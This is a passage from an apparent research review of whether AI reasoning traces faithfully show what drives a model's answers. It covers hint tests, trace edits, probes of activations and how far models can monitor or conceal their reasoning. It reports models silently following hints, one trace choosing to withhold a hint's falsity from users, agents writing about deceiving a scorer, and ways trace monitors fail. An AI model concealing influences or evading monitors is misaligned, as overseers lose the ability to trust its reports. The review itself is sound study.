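A model may also change its answer by chance. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without any hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. In a test with hints pointing to the right answers, those 16 changes could have looked like the influence of hints the model didn't mention. Hints that point to a wrong answer reduce this problem, since a model is less likely to pick a particular wrong answer by chance.

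### Twelve models and two ways of counting

Young used only misleading hints. He gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 cases where a written hint had changed the answer. He classified every case twice. First, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. For the second classification, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three other models judged the traces in which it found none.

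| Hint | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |
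| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The choice of method changes the rankings as well as the overall rate. The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models according to Claude, at 68.3%, and first according to the word search and panel, at 98.9%.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from traces in which the model mentions a hint but doesn't say it relied on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours C, says it will work out the answer itself, and then argues for C. The word search counts this trace as faithful because it contains "professor", but a judge who asks whether the argument depends on the professor may not. The mention is useful as a warning that the hint might have mattered, but it isn't enough to show why the model chose C.

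Even with the same instructions, two judge models can produce different faithfulness rates. Redwood Research repeated the Anthropic experiment with 30 models and could not reproduce the original results for DeepSeek-R1. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1 looked far more faithful than in the original study, but with the older Claude 3 Opus, its rate was close to the published one. Young's rate for R1 was 74.8%, compared with the original 39%, though his hints were also more explicit. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the exact hints and the classification method.

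Neither the size of a model nor the length of its traces explains the differences well. According to Claude, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, but scored 56.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9% with a median of 951 tokens. These are comparisons between models, so they don't show whether a larger thinking budget would make any one of them more faithful.

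### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

Users often see only the final answer, so it matters where a model mentions a hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the hints. The study covers 10,506 cases, including 186 in which the hint was the position of the answer rather than a sentence.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
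|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Signs of the hint appear in about a third of the answers and 88% of the traces. In 11.8% of cases (the last cell), they appear in neither.

Most of the 55.4% may reflect short answers rather than concealment. Young found that the models with the largest gaps usually gave a single letter as their final answer. For example, Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out in its trace which of the two main airways is wider and more vertical, noted that the answer key disagreed, and went with the key, answering only "C". An answer like this doesn't give a false reason, but the user still doesn't learn that the trace supported a different answer.

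A few examples are more troubling. In a question about diabetes and urinary infections, DeepSeek-R1's trace supported one option, but its final answer defended the hinted option with a detailed medical argument that appeared nowhere in the trace. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in one trace that it would not tell the user that the hinted option was false, "to avoid confusion". Young examined only about 60 cases in this way, so we don't know how common this behaviour is.

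The word search also misses paraphrases, such as "someone knowledgeable" instead of "the professor", and it counts words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear in a long trace for other reasons. The true share of cases with no sign of the hint could therefore be higher or lower than 11.8%.

### Newer models and correct hints

Redwood Research found that Anthropic overstated the problem when it wrote, in several reports on its models, that hint tests no longer work well because recent models rarely follow the hints. Every Claude model Redwood tested still followed some hints, although the newer ones followed misleading hints less often than the older ones.

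Redwood also found that all 30 models were less faithful when the hint was correct than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after the researcher removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint, and to 21 in a separate check that counted any mention of the hint. The direction of the result seems reliable, although most models had few correct hints.

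The gap plausibly arises because a model that follows a correct hint can find good arguments for the answer, and its trace may contain little else. A model that follows a wrong hint has to deal with the conflict between the hint and its own reasoning, which gives it a reason to mention the hint. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern is general, tests with misleading hints overstate how complete traces are when the model gets useful outside help.

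The newest GPT-5.6 models followed misleading hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But Redwood saw only summaries of their reasoning, so it can't tell whether the models or the summarizer left out the hints. An automated system ran the human-designed experiments, and the researcher reports being about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A network combines many influences in parallel, so any account a few sentences long has to omit some. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Their objection to treating every omission as a false account is fair, but if the omitted influence changed the answer, a reader who relies on the trace will be wrong about why the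 model chose that answer.

### Editing the trace

Edit tests change the trace instead of the prompt. Suppose someone has 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5 pens, and a model has to work out how many remain. It writes "4 × 6 = 24" and answers 19. The researchers change the 24 to 28, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If it now answers 23, the written number affected the answer. If it still answers 19, it either corrected the error or did not use the written number.

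In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made several such edits, cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and rewording the text. Young reports that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they deleted paragraphs from four-in-a-row traces.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked whether task difficulty explains this variation. They took traces that had led three small models to correct answers, inserted mistakes, and made the models continue from there. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and harder reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong.

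| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Harder reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the inserted mistakes caused more errors on tasks each model found harder. On school mathematics, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer, so that step could be wrong without changing the answer. Wrong answers on all three sets of tasks also tended to reuse material from the inserted mistake, which makes it less likely that the interruption alone confused the models.

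The exact rates are less certain. Human annotators checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that mistakes had carried through in none of the school mathematics cases, 15% of the general knowledge cases and 24% of the harder reasoning cases. The three task types rank in the same order as before, but the rise across them is smaller. Some of the original errors were correct answers that had been scored as wrong.

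In Jia and Mu's statistical model, task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of mistake for 0.8%. But the type of mistake can matter more than its small share suggests. In multi-step arithmetic, a wrong number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for a false statement in words. A model seems more likely to follow a mistake that enters directly into its next calculation.

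The third model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, is the only reasoning model in the comparison, and its results are the hardest to interpret. It rarely followed the mistakes, which could mean that it checks its written reasoning carefully or makes little use of it. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recoveries from explicit corrections, but the result depended heavily on the judge's instructions. In tests with Gemma, the share of recoveries judged silent ranged from 4% to 89%. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model isn't using its written reasoning.

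In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into Qwen3-4B's reasoning about whether requests were safe. The effect on the model's internal activations faded quickly in easy cases but lasted in hard ones. But the researchers defined hard cases as those where flawed steps clearly worsened the model's performance, so some of the difference follows from the definition.

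### Measuring the effect of each step

Inserted mistakes are artificial, because the model would rarely have written them itself. Resampling avoids this by keeping the original text up to some point and letting the model finish many times from there. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan and colleagues, compares the answers the model gives from just before and just after a step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a related measure, which they call a step's advantage:

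advantage = (chance of the original answer after the step) − (chance of the original answer before it).

They estimated these chances from 50 new completions at each step. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks that it might have made a mistake. The first, about the problem setup, did not change the chance of the original answer. The second, about the coordinates of one point, uncovered a sign error, and the chance rose from 52% to 94%.

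Reasoning steps that strongly affect the answer are rare. When Qwen3-1.7B worked on mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of its steps changed the chance of the original answer by clearly more than 10 percentage points, and the share was lower with thinking on. In correct thinking traces, the steps that had this effect were most often calculations or expressions of uncertainty.

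Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could identify the important steps by reading the text. Models without special training did poorly. Du and colleagues trained four more for the task and checked the 0.5% of steps that each ranked highest. In responses with a wrong answer, 55–60% of those steps were important, about the most that measurement noise allowed. In responses with a right answer, only 8–16% were, although a perfect judge could have reached about 72%. A reader can therefore follow a correct argument and still be poor at judging which step mattered. The main results are for a very small model. The largest judge had 32 billion parameters, so stronger judges might do better.

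A step can be necessary even when its advantage is zero. Suppose a model always tracks the ball under the five cups correctly by writing down its position after every swap. Wherever the researchers restart it, it writes the remaining positions and gives the right answer, so its chance of answering correctly is 100% before and after every step. Yet it might fail if it couldn't write down any positions. Du and colleagues acknowledge this point for logic problems.

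It also undermines one of their conclusions. With thinking on, the share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it started to reason. But the completions they sampled from the first step include all the reasoning that follows. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time with thinking and 10% without, its chance of success at the start of thinking is already 95%, even though the thinking accounts for the improvement. Measuring the model's internal activations is a better way to test whether it had settled on an answer early.

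Du and colleagues also combined resampling with a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one important step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The hint usually settled the answer, whatever the model wrote afterwards. A trace can therefore mention the hint, and pass the hint test, even if none of its sentences affects the answer.

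### When a task requires written reasoning

METR argues that the hint tests mostly involve influences too simple to need written reasoning. A model can read "the answer is C" and choose C without writing anything down. If it has to decode the hint first, it may need the trace as working memory, and then the steps should appear there. On this view, a trace is useful if it contains enough for an observer to detect the behaviour that matters, even if it doesn't name every influence.

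METR tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, so that guessing wouldn't work, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The hints ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails or program code. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. The researchers measured each hint's difficulty by asking the model to decode it without writing out any reasoning first.

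In 21,272 runs, the models received hints that they could not decode without written reasoning. Only three of the traces plausibly failed both to show the decoding steps and to mention the hint. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a model that writes out the calculation passes even if it claims it saw the calculation in a dream. Under the stricter requirement that the model acknowledge in its trace that it used a hint, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult hints.

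METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the original prompt, and asked whether the model had used a hint. It detected 99.3% of the runs with hints and correctly classified 96.2% of the runs without them. It did almost as well with hints so simple that the model didn't need its trace to understand them. In those cases, o3 probably detected the hint because the trace had no derivation leading to the answer, even though the problem was hard.

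These results are impressive, but METR notes that detection may be harder elsewhere. The prompt forcefully told the models to use the hints, which may have made them write about the hints more. The runs without hints also used easier problems, since the model had to be able to solve them, and this could have helped o3 tell the two groups apart. False alarms also matter, because if one run in 1,000 used a hint, a detector with these rates would wrongly flag about 38 runs for every real case.

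### How well the edit tests support this reply

The edit tests support the central part of METR's argument. In Jia and Mu's experiment, mistakes in the trace affected Gemma and Llama more on tasks that were difficult for them. Du and colleagues found that responses to competition problems nearly always contained at least one important step, while responses to easier problems often had none. METR reports that Google DeepMind researchers reached similar conclusions in parallel.

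The finding that judges can't identify the important steps doesn't contradict METR's result either. METR's detector had to recognize that a model was using a hint, but it didn't have to identify which sentence settled the answer. An observer may likewise be able to see that an agent is planning to delete a test without knowing which thought led it to decide.

The argument from necessity still has gaps. If a model needs its trace, the trace must carry the information, but nothing guarantees that a person can read it there. The theorems about written computation apply just as well to tokens in a private code as to English. METR found that the models it tested wrote readable steps under those conditions, but future training may not preserve this behavior.

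The other gap matters more for goal pursuit, because an action can be complicated while the reason for it is simple. An agent that breaks into a server has to work out how, probably writing much of that down, but it may need no reasoning to prefer a passing score to an honest failure. METR accepts that traces may not reveal simple behaviour, such as giving agreeable answers or acting slightly differently during an evaluation. The study by Yuan and colleagues may show a similar limit, since about half of the deceptive recommendations followed traces that seemed to be heading towards an honest one.

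### Training models to write informative traces

If faithfulness depends partly on training, developers may be able to improve it. Young hypothesizes that rewarding only the final answer encourages models to use hints in their reasoning and then give an answer that doesn't mention them. His data can't confirm this because he compared finished models that differ in many ways. He also cites an experiment in which training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between what a model wrote and what influenced it.

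Choosing a reward is difficult. Penalizing a model whenever its trace contains a bad intention may teach it to leave out the intention and keep the behaviour. METR points to this danger in earlier research. A model rewarded for mentioning hints could earn the reward by listing everything in the prompt, including details that had no effect. A good reward would have to depend on whether the stated influence changed the output, which researchers can check only when they control that influence.

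METR suggests studying another approach, in which developers train the model on paraphrased traces. Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps the meaning, so it would remove information the model had hidden in its choice of words. This could help keep the useful content of a trace in ordinary language, but it wouldn't make the model mention a simple influence that it never needed to write down.

### From short questions to long tasks

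Most of these tests end with a single short answer, but an agent's objective may affect hundreds of actions, and researchers usually can't add or remove it as they would a sentence about a professor. The closest equivalent in the agent experiments is the official fix that Sun and colleagues removed from software projects' histories. When the fix is present, GPT-5.6 Sol's commands show whether it read the fix, but the trace would have to show why it did so and whether it thought this was allowed.

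Resampling also takes much more work for agents. Sampling fifty completions at each of 300 actions would mean running parts of the task 15,000 times and restoring the files and programs to the right state before each run. If the agent has sent emails or changed a live website, an exact restart may be impossible.

By METR's argument, traces should be fairly informative about long, complicated plans, and the Hugging Face transcripts are consistent with this. In them, agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and about being out of scope. But the investigators could count only the motives that agents wrote down, and they did not use hint or edit tests in the count. An agent could have behaved more cautiously because one file name made the task look like a test, without writing anything about it.

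## Planning and reasoning inside the network

Researchers may find signs of a reason in a network's activations even if the model never writes it down. With access to the model's parameters, they can record activations at any point in the prompt or trace and check whether an answer or plan was settled before it appeared in the text.

### What a probe can and can't show

When a transformer processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model, the list has 2,880 entries. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers.

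To build a probe for the five cups, researchers would run the model on thousands of lists of swaps and save the activations after each swap, together with the ball's true position. They would train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. The simplest type, a linear probe, gives each cup c a score,

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c,

where h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w_c and the constant b_c. The probe predicts the cup with the highest score. If it finds the ball in new lists far more often than one time in five, the activations contain information about the ball's position.

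The model may not use that information, since activations can contain information that no later layer uses. A large probe may also work out the answer itself. The activations contain information about the swaps too, so the probe could learn to follow the ball even if the model can't.

Researchers use activation interventions to test whether a model uses the information in its activations. They change the activations while the model is running and see whether its output changes. In activation patching, for example, they copy activations from a run where the ball ended under cup 4 into a run where it ended under cup 2. If the model now answers 4, the copied activations influenced its answer. If the answer stays the same, the result is less informative, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

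### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku, without writing any reasoning, can choose a rhyme word before it writes the line that leads to it. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found activity in the network that corresponded to "rabbit", the word that then ended the line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green".

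This is planning on a small scale, since the model picks an end point and then chooses words that lead there. The interventions make the result stronger evidence than a probe alone would be. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites it with several other studies in which models selected later words before writing the ones in between. But a line of verse is only a few words long, so the result is weak evidence about whether a network can silently plan hundreds of actions.

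### Answers that precede the reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how early a reasoning model settles on its answer. The study gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B four-option questions from a corrected version of the general-knowledge test MMLU and from the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond.

The researchers cut each trace at many points and predicted the model's final answer in three ways. A probe read the activations up to the cut. In "forced answering", the model had to choose an option immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and named an answer if the text had reached one. Linear probes that read a single token did little better than chance, probably because no one token reliably holds the answer in a long trace. The researchers therefore used a probe that combines activations across tokens using learned weights.

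On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To compare the two benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near 0 means they rose at about the same rate.

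| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The researchers call reasoning "performative" if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option from the start, and this stayed the same while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. By this measure, R1's reasoning was performative on MMLU and genuine on GPQA. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, whose figure for performative reasoning on GPQA is still about half its figure on MMLU.

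The probe shows that the activations contain information about the final answer. Forced answering makes the result more convincing by showing that the model can already use that information to respond. But "performative" may suggest more pretence than the evidence supports. When a model strongly favours one option, it may still be reasonable to check the others, even if the check rarely changes the answer. Boppana and colleagues also note that reward training mainly rewards correct answers, so it does little to encourage a model to state early which answer it favours.

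Much of R1's text was unnecessary for reaching the answer, because it came after the answer was nearly settled. When the researchers stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and took the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA, which has harder questions, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

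How easy a question is depends on the model. The researchers repeated the MMLU test with smaller models trained on R1's outputs. On the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. On R1, which has 671 billion, it was accurate almost immediately. R1 probably had many of the answers stored in its weights, while the smaller model had to work them out.

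### Genuine changes of mind

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether R1 writes reconsiderations, realizations and backtracks when its confidence in an answer is already high. They counted 215 of 522 MMLU traces as confident because the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. The confident traces contained 0.020 of these passages per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces.

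In the study, confident traces contained a reconsideration, realization or backtrack about once every 50 steps, compared with once every 22 in the others. These figures support a weaker claim than the one in the abstract, which says that changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. Such passages are a sign of uncertainty, but they also appear fairly often when the model's answer is stable. The link to uncertainty fits d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's finding that written changes of strategy tend to appear when a model is having trouble.

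Some of the changes were clearly real. In a question about a Python print statement, the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

The researchers could not establish whether the activations or the text usually change first. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. R1 did not show this pattern on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS-120B the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on the number of steps and the size of shift the researchers chose. It is therefore unclear whether writing "wait" helps change a model's answer or reflects a change that has already happened.

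### Navigating a grid

An agent has to choose a series of actions, so its activations might contain a plan as well as an answer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for such a plan in GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a complete map of a square grid, written as text with one token per cell, and had to reach a goal cell by moving up, down, left or right. It reasoned before each move.

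The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open space to mazes. They ran the agent ten times on each grid and compared its moves with the shortest routes. A run failed if it took more than 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route.

On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were on a shortest route, and on the largest, 78.7% were. The share was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the agent was responding to the layout of the task rather than following a habit, such as a preference for moving right.

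The agent also handled an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. But when the researchers removed the door and left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its few moves off the shortest route, 75% were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of how keys work in games.

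A third layout had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key. With about 100 runs of each type, that difference in success could easily be due to chance.

### The decoded map

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations just before the agent began to reason. Each probe used the activations and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right about 39% of the time, compared with about 76% for a probe with an extra layer, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

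The resulting maps were blurred. The probe often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, and it was poor at finding walls. But its best guesses for the agent and the goal averaged less than two steps from the true positions, even on the largest grids.

These maps might explain some of the agent's mistakes. If its internal map puts the goal one cell too far left, a move left could be sensible on that map but wrong in the actual grid. The researchers found that 57.9% of the wrong moves were correct on the decoded map. They conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues asked a similar question about skills, but these researchers compare an agent's actions with what it seems to believe.

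This conclusion needs more support. An arbitrary distortion of the map would also make some wrong moves look right, so the 57.9% means little without comparing it with the result for randomly blurred maps. Overall, the agent's moves matched the real grid better (86.9%) than the decoded one (82.5%). The decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gave each move more chances to count as correct.

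The interventions gave only weak evidence that the agent used the map. The researchers patched in activations from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. This changed the agent's move only when they patched all the layers at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. They saw no effect when they patched a single layer at the tokens where the probe had found the map. The network may spread the information over many layers, or the decoded map may be partly a by-product.

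### From longer plans to the next move

To look for plans, the researchers trained another probe to predict the agent's next ten moves. It had to predict them all at once, so that it couldn't predict the first move and then extend the route by itself. They counted a prediction of N moves as correct only if all N were correct, so random guesses among four directions would succeed with probability 0.25ᴺ.

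They compared activations from just before the agent reasoned with activations from just after, when it was about to make its first move. Reasoning raised the probe's accuracy for the next move from 41.5% to 66.5%. The activations after reasoning were more informative for sequences of up to four moves, but those from before reasoning were better for five or more, with an accuracy of 7.3% for five moves and 3.8% for seven. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The researchers conclude that reasoning shifts the model's representations away from the wider layout and longer plans and towards choosing the next action.

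The finding about the next move is fairly strong, but the evidence for longer plans is thin. Routes through a grid are not random, so 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, is too low a baseline for the 7.3% success rate on five moves. If the agent continues in the same direction 70% of the time, a probe that guessed a direction at random and repeated it would get all five moves right in 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or about 6%, of cases. The test set also had only 300 runs, so 7.3% is about 22 of them.

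The shift may also reflect where the researchers looked. Just before a move, the network has to produce the token for that move, so its activations at that point should be especially informative about the move. A longer plan may still be present in the text of the trace or its activations, which the model can use through attention. The study shows that longer plans are harder to read from the activations at one point after reasoning, but not that the agent has dropped them. The results are consistent with the myopic choices Chen and colleagues found in four-in-a-row but don't independently confirm that finding.

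### How much a model can do without writing

Newer models appear to need less written reasoning for a given task. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how several stages of development affect a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. It found that lower base-model perplexity and some changes in architecture improve this ability.

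Perplexity measures how well a base model, which has had no training on instructions or rewarded answers, predicts the actual next token. If pᵢ is the probability that it gives to the token that comes next at position i in a text of N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

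In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published log-perplexity figures for the company's models on text from its internal codebase. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 and a recent model had about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from about 40% to 47%.

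Better prediction plausibly helps a model reason silently because some tokens are hard to predict without working something out. If a document gives a sum and then its result, the network must calculate the result within a single pass to predict it well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished models can do without a reasoning trace. The correlation alone doesn't show that better prediction causes this ability, because models with lower perplexity may also differ in size and design.

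The same figures suggest how much written reasoning can add. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. In the same period, OpenAI's models went from solving almost no hard planning tasks to rivalling an established planner. Perplexity has fallen substantially since GPT-5.3, though, so later models may solve more of these tasks without written reasoning. Perplexity comparisons across the whole period are rough because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens.

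Changes in architecture can add silent computation more directly. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its design to let models think for longer before each token. One way to do this is a looped transformer, which passes the activations through the same layers several times. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design. Looping r times makes the longest chain of dependent steps about r times as long. For example, a 50-layer model that loops four times has a chain of 200 layers before it writes anything. The same model without looping has a chain of about 50,000 layers after writing 1,000 tokens, so looping four times is far from a replacement for a long trace.

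It is unclear how much of Astra's ability to reason without a written trace comes from its architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture. Korbak is also an author of the November study, which found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a written trace. Both claims can be true if the effect of architecture in Astra was small.

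Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that newer models can also shape their traces more than models from early 2026 could. In the November study, researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as the models become more intelligent.

Developers can influence how quickly this happens. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer traces made models easier to monitor, and that observers who saw only actions and answers did far worse than those who read the trace. A smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger model with a short one, and is then easier to monitor. But Inc. Russia notes that the smaller model needs more computation, which gives companies a financial reason to choose the larger one.

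### Is reasoning essentially latent?

Some researchers conclude from evidence like this that the reasoning happens in the model's internal states rather than in the text. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three explanations of why extended reasoning helps: the reasoning happens mainly in the written text, it happens mainly in a changing series of internal states, or the extra computation helps whatever form it takes. Wang argues that internal states should be the default explanation, but accepts that the answer may vary between tasks.

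The best evidence for this view comes from interventions. Wang cites experiments in which researchers improved a model's reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking it to write out its steps. In other experiments, models that reasoned in activations instead of words did better on tasks that required backtracking. Wang considers evidence from probes alone only suggestive, and acknowledges that many of the interventions did not hold the amount of computation constant.

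Other experiments replaced the written steps with meaningless filler tokens, and the models kept much of the benefit on some tasks. Wang counts these results as evidence that extra computation matters more than the words. But filler tokens only let the network compute more in parallel. They don't let it pass an intermediate result from the top layer back to the bottom, so they can't replace the written positions in the five-cups puzzle.

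Whether reasoning counts as "latent" depends partly on how the term is defined. A model computes each written step in its activations and then processes that step as input, so a model that writes "the ball is under cup 3" is using both its activations and the text. A more useful question is whether the model could have reached the same answer without the text.

R1 could usually answer general-knowledge questions without its reasoning trace, but it seems to have needed at least part of the trace for graduate-level questions. Long calculations provide stronger evidence that models need written reasoning, since the models that Sinha and colleagues tested could add up only very short lists without it. In the edit tests, damage to the reasoning text also usually mattered more on harder tasks.

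Wang's default is therefore reasonable for short questions but misleading for tasks that need many dependent steps. OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this distinction. OpenAI reports no sign that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of the model evading a monitor may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

The comparison of R1 with smaller models suggests that the boundary between these types of task moves as models improve. If OpenAI's expectations are right, future models will handle more of today's hard questions in the same way. Agents that work for hours or days differ because they have to keep intermediate results somewhere. As long as they keep them in readable text or files, an observer can follow much of how they carry out a plan, even if they never write down why they chose it.

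## How to evaluate a model that reasons before it acts

An evaluator of a reasoning model has to decide how much the model may think, how many times to run each task, what counts as success and how far to trust the reasoning trace. These decisions can greatly change the result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule alone changed one common measure of capability by a factor of more than 20.

### Success at each budget

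A score such as "solves 40% of the tasks" describes a model working within some budget. To see how the score depends on the budget, researchers can give an agent a high token limit and record when it first solves each task. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with a limit of 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 0.8 million tokens in one attempt, 2 million in another and 6 million in a third, and fails in the other two. Its success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 2.5 million and 60% at 10 million. In general, the success rate at a budget of t tokens is

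S(t) = (runs that solve the task within t tokens) / (all runs),

and averaging over the tasks gives a curve for the whole test. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

AISI's cybersecurity tests show how much a low token limit can understate a model's ability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute gives each model only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. From the results it estimates an 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when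 AISI described it in May 2026. But the extra tokens clearly helped, since the models solved around 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more.

A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The limit also affects estimates of progress, because newer models gain more from a higher limit. For models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

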